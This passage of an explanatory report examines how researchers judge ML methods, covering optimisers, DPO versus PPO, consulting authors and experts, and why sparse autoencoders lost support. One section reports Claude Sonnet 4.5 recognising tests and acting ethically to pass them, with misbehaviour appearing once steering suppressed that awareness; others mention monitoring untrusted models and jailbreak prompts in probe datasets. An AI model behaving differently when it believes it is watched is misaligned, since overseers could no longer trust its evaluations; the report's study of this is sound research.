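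AdamW also benefited from something like Hooker's lottery. It updates each weight separately, so engineers can split its work across any number of chips. Muon and SOAP need whole matrices, so Khona and colleagues had to write new software to split their work efficiently.

Whether Muon is better still depends on what the user is short of:

- **Time.** In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon had a lower error than AdamW after the same number of steps on models from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But each step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate error levels sooner.
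- **Tuning.** *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon won all 20 comparisons on equal amounts of data. Someone who could try only one randomly chosen configuration, however, lost nearly twice as much performance with Muon as with AdamW.
- **Performance after further training.** Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough initial training data, models trained with AdamW come out ahead after fine-tuning. In larger models this happens with less data per parameter.

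The last result matters most for someone running short experiments, because a test that stops after the initial training would not show the reversal.

### Direct preference optimisation

Alignment researchers faced a similar choice over how to train language models on preference data, in which a person or another model has compared two answers to the same prompt. In the older procedure, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to earn higher scores without straying too far from its starting point.

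Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced this loop with a single loss function. They started from a known result about the model π that strikes the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model, π_ref. For that model, the reward for answer y to prompt x must be

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here β sets how strongly training discourages drift, and Z(x) is a quantity that depends only on the prompt and is expensive to calculate. But a standard model of preferences needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. That leaves the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO):

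loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. At the start, π and π_ref are the same, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

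DPO takes less compute than PPO because it needs no separate reward model and skips the slow step of having the language model write answers during training. It also needs no value model, an extra network that PPO uses to estimate future reward.

In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. It soon became popular with researchers. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that methods like DPO often led academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. One possible reason is that universities have less computing power than companies. If so, DPO became popular in papers more because it needs less computing power than because of its results.

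Xu and colleagues also found that DPO's elegant formula, like that of CCS, has solutions that nobody wanted. In one example, the starting model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. The preference data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO can reach its minimum loss by giving the first answer a probability of 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9, because the loss depends only on answers in the data. PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model rules this out.

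In their experiments, PPO usually did better. On a dialogue task, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On hard programming problems, PPO raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while the DPO model's rate fell to zero and it produced meaningless code. A badly configured run could partly explain DPO's collapse, so the result is stronger evidence that PPO did better on these problems than of how much better.

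The team also showed that earlier comparisons could have been unfair to PPO. On introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. With three changes, including processing far more examples at each step, PPO raised the rate to 44.4%. A researcher who had tried only the basic version would have concluded that PPO hurts performance.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and PPO on five datasets and scored it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher out of 100. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5).

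The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. The model's average score was 56.8 before training with either method. After DPO, it ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on which of 14 datasets the team used. On the best dataset, DPO raised the score by 4.2 points and PPO raised it by 5.4, to 62.2. A team with little money would probably have done better to use DPO and spend the savings on finding good data.

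Companies seldom publish complete training recipes, so it is unclear how many labs used each method in 2025 and 2026. Some published recipes combine DPO with reinforcement learning. Meta said it trained Llama 4, released in April 2025, with reinforcement learning followed by a light round of DPO, and the Allen Institute for AI used DPO before reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 later that year. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with a relative of PPO that takes less compute because it has no value model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions reinforcement learning in the training of Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't name the algorithm.

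DPO has therefore remained useful, but it has not made reinforcement learning obsolete. Reinforcement learning has become cheaper too, and it has an advantage on problems such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the model's new answers.

### Steering with a single pair of prompts

In 2025, a method that needs very few resources helped Anthropic examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. According to Google DeepMind, this was because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

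Anthropic's researchers wanted to see how the model would behave if it didn't think it was in a test. They made a steering vector with the recipe described at the start of this report, but used only one example on each side. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the two prompts as something like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this vector as the model answered, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%.

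This vector worked best of the methods they tried, including sparse autoencoders, which take far more resources to develop and train. Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would supply cleaner directions for concepts like this one. Nanda attributes the result to the researchers already knowing which concept they were looking for, and says simple tools tend to work better in that situation.

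This is only one case, and the 8% does not measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering reduced the model's awareness of being tested without removing it, and changing activations can have side effects that look like misbehaviour. The result also depended on which vector the researchers used, since several others stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it behave worse. Each vector took only two prompts to make, so the researchers could try many. But if they had kept the one that produced the most misbehaviour, they would have exaggerated the problem.

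## What can authors and other experts tell you?

A researcher who doesn't yet have the resources to test a method well can ask people about it. Its authors know things they left out of the paper, and other experts have opinions about which ideas will work.

### Learning to build a laser

In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced this new gas laser, which worked at atmospheric pressure, the year before. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several groups had tried. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

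Collins described one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and the wire's inductance, which resists changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

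Many groups failed even after a visit, because the people they visited didn't fully understand the laser either. One developer had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked. Experts' advice could also be misleading. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

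Some scientists also held details back because they saw other laboratories as competitors. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which is an effective way to withhold details from a visitor who doesn't know what to ask.

Collins found the laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, which is a poor way to find a group that had built a laser alone. He therefore also sent a questionnaire to physics departments, checked grant applications and looked for papers that cited the original work. These searches found three, four and one of the seven laboratories, and no new ones. If an isolated group was as easy to find as the others, and the searches were independent, the chance that all three missed it was

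4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7 ≈ 21%

Collins could have missed a group that succeeded using only the literature. Still, the failed attempts and the capacitor story are good evidence that contact helped.

Unlike laser builders, machine learning researchers can copy a program exactly. But released code can differ from the paper, as KnowRL's did, and it usually contains no record of what the authors tried and dropped. Someone writing to authors could ask for the complete settings and logs of one successful run, along with a list of what failed. They can ask for these without knowing in advance which detail matters.

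### Do replies from authors cause success?

Raff reproduced 22 of 26 papers when the authors replied to him, and only one of 24 when they didn't. Collins's account suggests that the replies supplied know-how missing from the papers. The other explanation is that careful authors are more likely to reply, and their papers are easier to reproduce even without the reply.

The statistician Jerome Cornfield worked out in the 1950s, during the debate over smoking and lung cancer, how strong a hidden trait must be to explain a difference like this on its own. If replies had no effect, then

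(share of careful authors among those who replied) ÷ (share among those who didn't) ≥ (success rate with a reply) ÷ (success rate without)

The right-hand side is 85% ÷ 4%, or about 20. Even if every author who replied was careful, at most about 5% of those who didn't reply could have been. It's hard to believe that careful people are that rare among authors who miss an email.

However, the 4% is based on a single success. The true rate could plausibly have been as high as 21%, in which case the ratio would be about 4 and as many as a quarter of the silent authors could have been careful. Carefulness is also only one possible explanation. Authors who know that their method is fragile have a reason not to reply, and Raff may have given up sooner on papers when he got no answer. The replies probably helped, but less than the raw figures suggest.

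A cleaner test would be to write questions for every paper that causes trouble and send a random half of them. Psychologists have tried something similar. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports a large attempt to replicate the mortality salience effect, the finding that people defend their own culture more strongly after thinking about death. Some laboratories had help from the original authors and others did not. The analysis published in 2022 covered 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories (Lakens, 2022).

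Klein's team tried to replicate the mortality salience effect with and without the original authors' help, and it didn't appear either way. The results don't show whether such help is useful, because no amount of advice can produce an effect that doesn't exist. FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects* quotes Klein's team calling the results "non-diagnostic" on this question. The study does weaken the common defence that a finding failed to replicate because the replicators lacked the original team's skill.

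Lakens describes a similar case, the action-sentence compatibility effect, which is a supposed link between understanding a sentence about movement and making that movement. The original study had three experiments, with 44, 70 and 72 people. Its authors later joined a replication with 1,278 people, which found effects close to zero.

In machine learning, authors usually have some version of their method that works on their own machines, so their advice is more likely to help. Emailing them also takes little time. But Raff emailed authors only after having trouble with their papers, so a reply to someone who hasn't yet tried the method is probably weaker evidence than the likelihood ratio of 6.5 suggests.

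### What access costs

Helping other people takes time away from research. One inventor of the TEA laser told Collins that the demand for lectures and conference appearances had stopped development for a full year, during which the inventor travelled 86,000 miles. The British laboratory that helped the others most became harder to reach as enquiries increased. A failure to reply is therefore weaker evidence of a problem when a method is very popular than when few people write to its authors.

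Newcomers get their know-how mainly from a mentor, and that affects which methods they choose. Suppose a new researcher would need two months to get an unfamiliar method working alone, but two weeks with a mentor who has used it. In a four-month fellowship, the mentor's method is the sensible choice even if another is somewhat better.

Mentors may also draw up the list of projects. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety, full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute write proposals and pitch them to the fellows. Baig, Joren and Benton collected 93 of these proposals for *TASTE* (2026), from three areas: monitoring and restricting untrusted models, building models with deliberate flaws to study them, and supervising models more capable than their supervisors.

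This shows who writes the options, but not what the fellows would have chosen otherwise. Measuring a mentor's influence would require comparing similar newcomers who happened to get different mentors and seeing which methods they still used a few years later.

If mentors have a large influence, the number of people using a method partly reflects how many mentors teach it. Ten papers by one mentor's fellows would then be much weaker evidence for the method than ten by people who chose it independently. This matters for judging the early spread of sparse autoencoders.

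### What do authors think of their own papers?

Authors are unlikely to give a useful answer when asked whether their method is good. It may work better to ask them to rank their own papers, because they can't put them all first. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) tried this at ICML 2023 for *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*. Before the reviews came out, 1,342 researchers who had submitted more than one paper ranked their submissions by quality.

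The team then counted the citations that 1,527 of the papers, by 797 authors, received over 16 months. The papers that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. The difference between typical papers was smaller, with a median among accepted papers of eight citations for authors' first choices and six for their last.

Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. The table shows the results of splitting each author's papers by the author's own ranking, and then by the reviewers' final scores. The 75th percentile is the count that a quarter of papers exceeded.

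| Papers and how the team split them | Average citations: top, bottom | 75th percentile: top, bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, by author's ranking | 27.4, 13.8 | 21, 15 |
| Accepted, by review score | 25.6, 17.6 | 21, 15 |
| Rejected, by author's ranking | 12.4, 6.4 | 8, 5 |
| Rejected, by review score | 10.0, 9.2 | 7, 6 |

Among accepted papers, the authors' advantage over reviewers seems to depend on a single paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers scored it below the same authors' other submissions. Each average covers 280 authors, so if the paper counts once in each comparison, removing it cuts the gap in average citations from 13.5 to about 10 for authors' rankings and raises it from 8 to about 11 for review scores. The 75th percentiles are the same for both. The evidence that authors did better than reviewers is stronger for rejected papers, where review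 scores were almost no help.

The ranking is also a modest signal. The gap between first and last choices was widest at 35 citations, which 16.8% of first choices and 6.8% of last choices exceeded. Among these papers, those with more than 35 citations were therefore about 1.5 times as likely to have been ranked first as the rest. That likelihood ratio is similar to the one for stated hyperparameters in Raff's study of reproduction.

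Authors may also promote the papers they like best. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after removing self-citations. They also argue that conference publicity couldn't have produced citations within the first two months. But more than a quarter of the submissions were online before the submission deadline, so promotion could have started much earlier.

GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark code projects, are a slightly more direct sign of use than citations. Accepted papers that authors ranked first averaged 755 stars, while those they ranked last averaged 347, but only 232 authors had several papers with code that the team could match.

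Someone choosing between two methods from the same group can ask its members which one they would build on. Their answer can't help in choosing between groups, because they are comparing only their own methods.

### Can experts predict which findings will replicate?

People with no stake in a method may judge it more fairly than its authors. SCORE, the large programme in the social and behavioural sciences, asked outsiders to forecast which of 3,000 papers would replicate. One project, Replication Markets, combined surveys with prediction markets. In these markets, people trade assets that pay out if a finding replicates, so the price serves as a forecast. The other project, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each paper and then combined their estimates.

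*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports a median accuracy of 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussion groups. The Center for Open Science gives success rates of 76% and 78%, which are the tops of the paper's ranges and come from the best-performing measure in each case. Both medians are based on only 37 replications, so the 73% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 85%.

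If forecasters were equally good at recognising successes and failures, 73% accuracy would give a favourable forecast a likelihood ratio of 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.7. Such a forecast would raise a finding's chance of replicating from 50% to 73%. That is useful, but Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that running a replication is much more informative.

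Three automated systems from SCORE did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spread of their ratings somewhat resembled that of human judgements, but the ratings didn't predict which claims would replicate.

Newer programs have done better in a public competition, which scores forecasts by

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

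where the outcome is 1 if a claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Giving every claim a 50% chance scores 0.25, and lower is better. In the first round, in 2025, none of ten teams beat 0.25. For the second round the teams could train on the results of the first, and all 15 beat it. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

The third round used studies of health behaviour from a different replication project, and only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25. The programs could still distinguish somewhat between claims that replicated and claims that didn't. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that 61% of the claims the programs rated in the top fifth replicated, against 29% of those in the bottom fifth. But the programs' probabilities were too high, perhaps because more claims had replicated in the earlier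 rounds. With only 41 claims, chance may also have played a part.

A forecaster trained on psychology could easily have more trouble with machine learning, where the usual reasons for failure are different. Predicting whether a method will stay useful is also harder than predicting whether it will replicate, because a method can replicate perfectly and still perform worse than a simpler one.

### Do alignment researchers agree on what looks promising?

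One can check whether alignment researchers agree about which ideas are good before asking whether they are right. For TASTE, a test of judgement about research proposals, Baig and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

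Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, they agreed in 68% of the 65 comparisons in which a researcher reported strong confidence, but in only 49% of all comparisons. Averaging two partners' original scores didn't raise agreement, so the discussion seems to have done more than cancel out noise.

A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second conversation can fix a misreading, but it usually takes an experiment to find out whether a technique generalises.

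For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with those preferences 77% of the time. The best of the AI models they tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and the rest were close to chance. The team chose these pairs for having a clear winner, so the 77% is weak evidence of how often experts would agree on a typical pair of ideas.

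All of these figures measure agreement, because nobody carried out the proposals. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability a, independently of each other. They then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If two researchers compare the same two proposals, and each independently picks the better one with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². This equals 68% if a is 80%, but also if a is 20%, when both researchers usually pick the worse proposal. Researchers who learned from the same mentors and read the same papers could easily share mistakes, in which case the formula's assumption of independence fails. High agreement could therefore mean that they are good judges or that they have the same tastes.

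The team also entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers in natural language processing an idea to carry out, written either by an expert or by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. In an earlier study, experts had rated the models' ideas as more novel than the human ones. Once researchers had carried out the ideas, ratings of the models' ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Experts had responded to something in the proposals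 that the finished work lacked. The final ratings are still opinions, but they are better evidence than the earlier ones because the reviewers could see the results.

### When trying ideas is quicker than judging them

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for ways to train a model out of a known fault, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The team then measured results directly by training a small model with each of the 30 ideas, which covered seven faults.

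Teams of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same faults for up to 48 hours, proposing a method, training the model for about half an hour, looking at the score and trying again. On each benchmark, the score was

(new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

so raising a result from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. The overall score multiplied these numbers together and took the appropriate root, so a method that failed to improve any one of the three to five benchmarks scored zero. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero.

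The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the faults, no human idea scored above zero. Experienced researchers' first attempts therefore often failed by this strict standard, even on problems they had published on.

The comparison was very uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and for each fault the AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with only about four human ideas. If all the attempts had been equally good on average and their scores independent, the best of about 154 would have been an AI attempt 97% of the time, and the AI agents would have won on all seven faults about 82% of the time. The result is good evidence that making many quick attempts helps, but weak evidence that the agents have better ideas.

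A second experiment tests expert guidance more directly. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an expert's choice of where to start made no detectable difference. Agents given a human idea could abandon it after a fair try, and both groups had read the same research literature, so all of them had access to human knowledge.

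The agents also favored certain methods, apparently because of that literature. Of their methods for correcting a model that gives in to users, 98% trained the model on its own better answers. Of those for correcting power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. Newcomers without a mentor might converge on popular methods in a similar way.

These faults suited trial and error because each attempt took half an hour and the benchmarks gave a quick score. A researcher choosing a deception detector for future models has no such score, so they have to rely more on expert judgement, even though experts get less feedback to correct it.

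People still made one important choice in the experiment, which was how to measure success. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests of the same fault. An expert's advice on how to test a method may therefore be more useful than their opinion of whether it will work.

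## Why did sparse autoencoders spread and then lose support?

In 2024, interpretability researchers would often have advised a newcomer to learn sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers hoped would turn a model's activations into a list of concepts that people could read. By March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of the previous year on SAEs, was cutting back its work on them and suspected that the whole field had invested too much in them.

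### One neuron, several concepts

A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activation is a number. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could read a model by looking at which neurons were active. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in a model that recognises images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic rated how well a person could explain the neurons of a small language model, using a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

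The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activations. For example, Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B represents each word or piece of a word with 2,304 numbers. Only 2,304 directions can all be at right angles to one another in that space, but far more can be nearly at right angles. The slight overlaps do little harm if only a few concepts are active at a time. On this view, a neuron looks confusing because it contributes to the directions of many concepts.

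### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded at one place in a model. For a list of activations x, it calculates

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, turns x into a much longer list z, which gives the strength of each "feature". ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be switched off. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and each column is a direction meant to match one concept. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, which should be close to x. A dictionary often has 32 times as many directions as x has numbers, which is 73,728 directions for Gemma 2 2B.

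Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and error.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly with the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, or with (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. Training also holds every direction's length at 1. Otherwise the SAE could cut the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction's length, without setting any strength to zero.

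The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE understate how strong its features are. If λ is 1 and a feature's true strength is 5, an estimate of 5 gives a total loss of 5, but an estimate of 4.5 gives a lower loss of 4.75, made up of a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5. Several later designs avoid this, including TopK SAEs, which drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

The loss has no term for what a feature means. After training, researchers or a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name. Researchers can check the name by testing whether it predicts which new texts will activate the feature.

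### From two papers to Golden Gate Claude

Barez and colleagues trace the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders to the 1990s, when neuroscientists broke natural images into sparse components and found that these resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to. In autumn 2023, two groups applied the idea to small language models within weeks of each other. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both groups found features that people could recognise, such as one for DNA sequences.

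Researchers next tested whether the method would work on large models. In May 2024 Anthropic reported SAEs with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and in June OpenAI reported one with 16 million for GPT-4. Anthropic also briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up the feature for it.

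Many researchers joined in, and many designed new SAEs that reconstructed activations better with the same number of active features. The undated essay *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the number of excited young people Nanda was mentoring.

### The five signals in mid-2024

Somebody choosing a method that summer could have seen the following.

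| Signal | What was visible in mid-2024 |
|---|---|
| Venue | Mixed. ICLR had accepted the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic published its papers on its own website, and OpenAI's was a preprint. |
| Elegance | Very strong. The method followed from one idea about how networks store concepts, needed no labels and had a famous demonstration. |
| Cost | Low for small open models, which one graphics card could handle. High for the largest models, which only their developers could study. |
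| Access to authors | Very good. Leading authors answered questions on public forums, and some mentored newcomers. |
| Reproduction | Strong in one respect. Several groups had found readable features in different models. Hardly anyone had compared SAEs with simpler methods on a practical task. |

Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that SAEs reconstructed activations poorly. When researchers replaced a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

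Few people noticed, partly because of how papers reported the damage. A common score was

loss recovered = (error with the layer zeroed − error with the SAE) ÷ (error with the layer zeroed − original error)

In an invented example, a model's prediction error is 2.0. Setting a layer's activations to zero raises the error to 12.0, while replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to only 2.3, so the SAE has "recovered" 97% of the loss. This percentage is misleadingly high because zeroing a layer damages the model so badly that almost any replacement would score well. The remaining gap also matters, since developers may need many times more computing power to reduce the error from 2.3 to 2.0.

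Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work, largely agreed with Bushnaq and said this score gave misleadingly large numbers. Nanda replied that nobody really knew how to evaluate SAEs, but guessed that they could still be useful. So someone who read that forum thread could have learned from the leading researchers that the field had no good measure of success.

### Detecting harmful intent

The DeepMind team eventually tested SAEs on a task that people cared about for its own sake. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to use them to detect whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose.

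The training set for the probes contained 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. Some alarming prompts were turned into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Both changes were meant to make the task harder. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were absent from the training set.

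The team expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in thousands of activations, including accidental ones that hold only in the training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on meaningful concepts, which ought to carry over better to new prompts.

The linear probe instead did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring over 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it well and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

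Another check suggested one reason. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the real activations x. Probe performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was discarding information that mattered more when the prompts were unfamiliar.

The test was somewhat unfair to SAEs. The linear probe scored almost 1, so an SAE could at best tie it. The team had also used SAE features to clean the data. One feature separated the two classes by responding to question marks, since only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that cleaning, the linear probe would probably have learned the same shortcut and done worse.

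Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their own prediction. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to represent it. That would weaken the case against SAEs as a scientific tool, but it would still be a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model for harmful intent.

This experiment was only one of the reasons the DeepMind team changed course. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for steering and for removing dangerous knowledge from models, and Apollo Research had found linear probes better at detecting deception. Anthropic, however, had reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. The DeepMind team worried most about how few successes SAEs had against well-built baselines. It reasoned that such successes shouldn't be so hard to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

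### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* because any single dataset could be a bad match for SAEs. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players to guessing whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

They designed the experiment to imitate a researcher who wants the best available probe. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, chose the one that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. Any improvement in the test score shows how much SAEs would help that researcher. Choosing the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have exaggerated the benefit.

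With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The team had expected this, since an SAE loses some information. It hoped for better results in harder conditions, where a limited set of meaningful features might prevent mistakes, so it tried as few as two training examples and classes that made up only 5% of the data. The procedure then chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but there was still no meaningful average gain. SAE probes also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the team corrupted some of the training labels, and often when it changed the test data, for example by translating the text.

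Some early results had looked promising. An SAE probe that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when it could use only the last word. But the ordinary probes were still limited to the last word. When the team let them use the whole text too, the SAE probe's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

SAE features also revealed that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, but the team found that it could learn the same thing from an ordinary probe.

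Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan helped write both reports, so this one doesn't independently confirm the DeepMind result. But they had little reason to want SAEs to fail, because they had spent a long time trying to make them work.

### Steering and readable features

Golden Gate Claude had made SAEs look like a good way to control a model. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, put this to the test. A language model judges each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the intended concept (C), follows the user's instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

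3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that is all about a bridge but ignores the question would therefore get nothing. Simply telling the model in the prompt what to write about worked best, and SAEs weren't competitive.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a later comparison of ways to steer Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. An ordinary steering vector scored 84.5, while the same procedure applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case described earlier, SAEs also failed to beat a vector made from a single pair of prompts.

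Readability is a weak guide for researchers choosing an SAE to steer a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. They measured readability by how well a language model's description of a feature predicted where it would be active, and usefulness for steering by the AxBench score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.30. This means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more readable one would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the two qualities were unrelated.

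They then kept only the features that most changed the model's predictions about the next word. This improved steering by about half over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with readability fell to roughly zero. A researcher who judged SAEs by their readable features relied on a weak signal, which was even weaker among the features that worked best.

### Do SAEs find the right features?

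Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got around this by creating artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. The researchers then trained four SAE designs, giving each one the correct number of features and the average number active at once.

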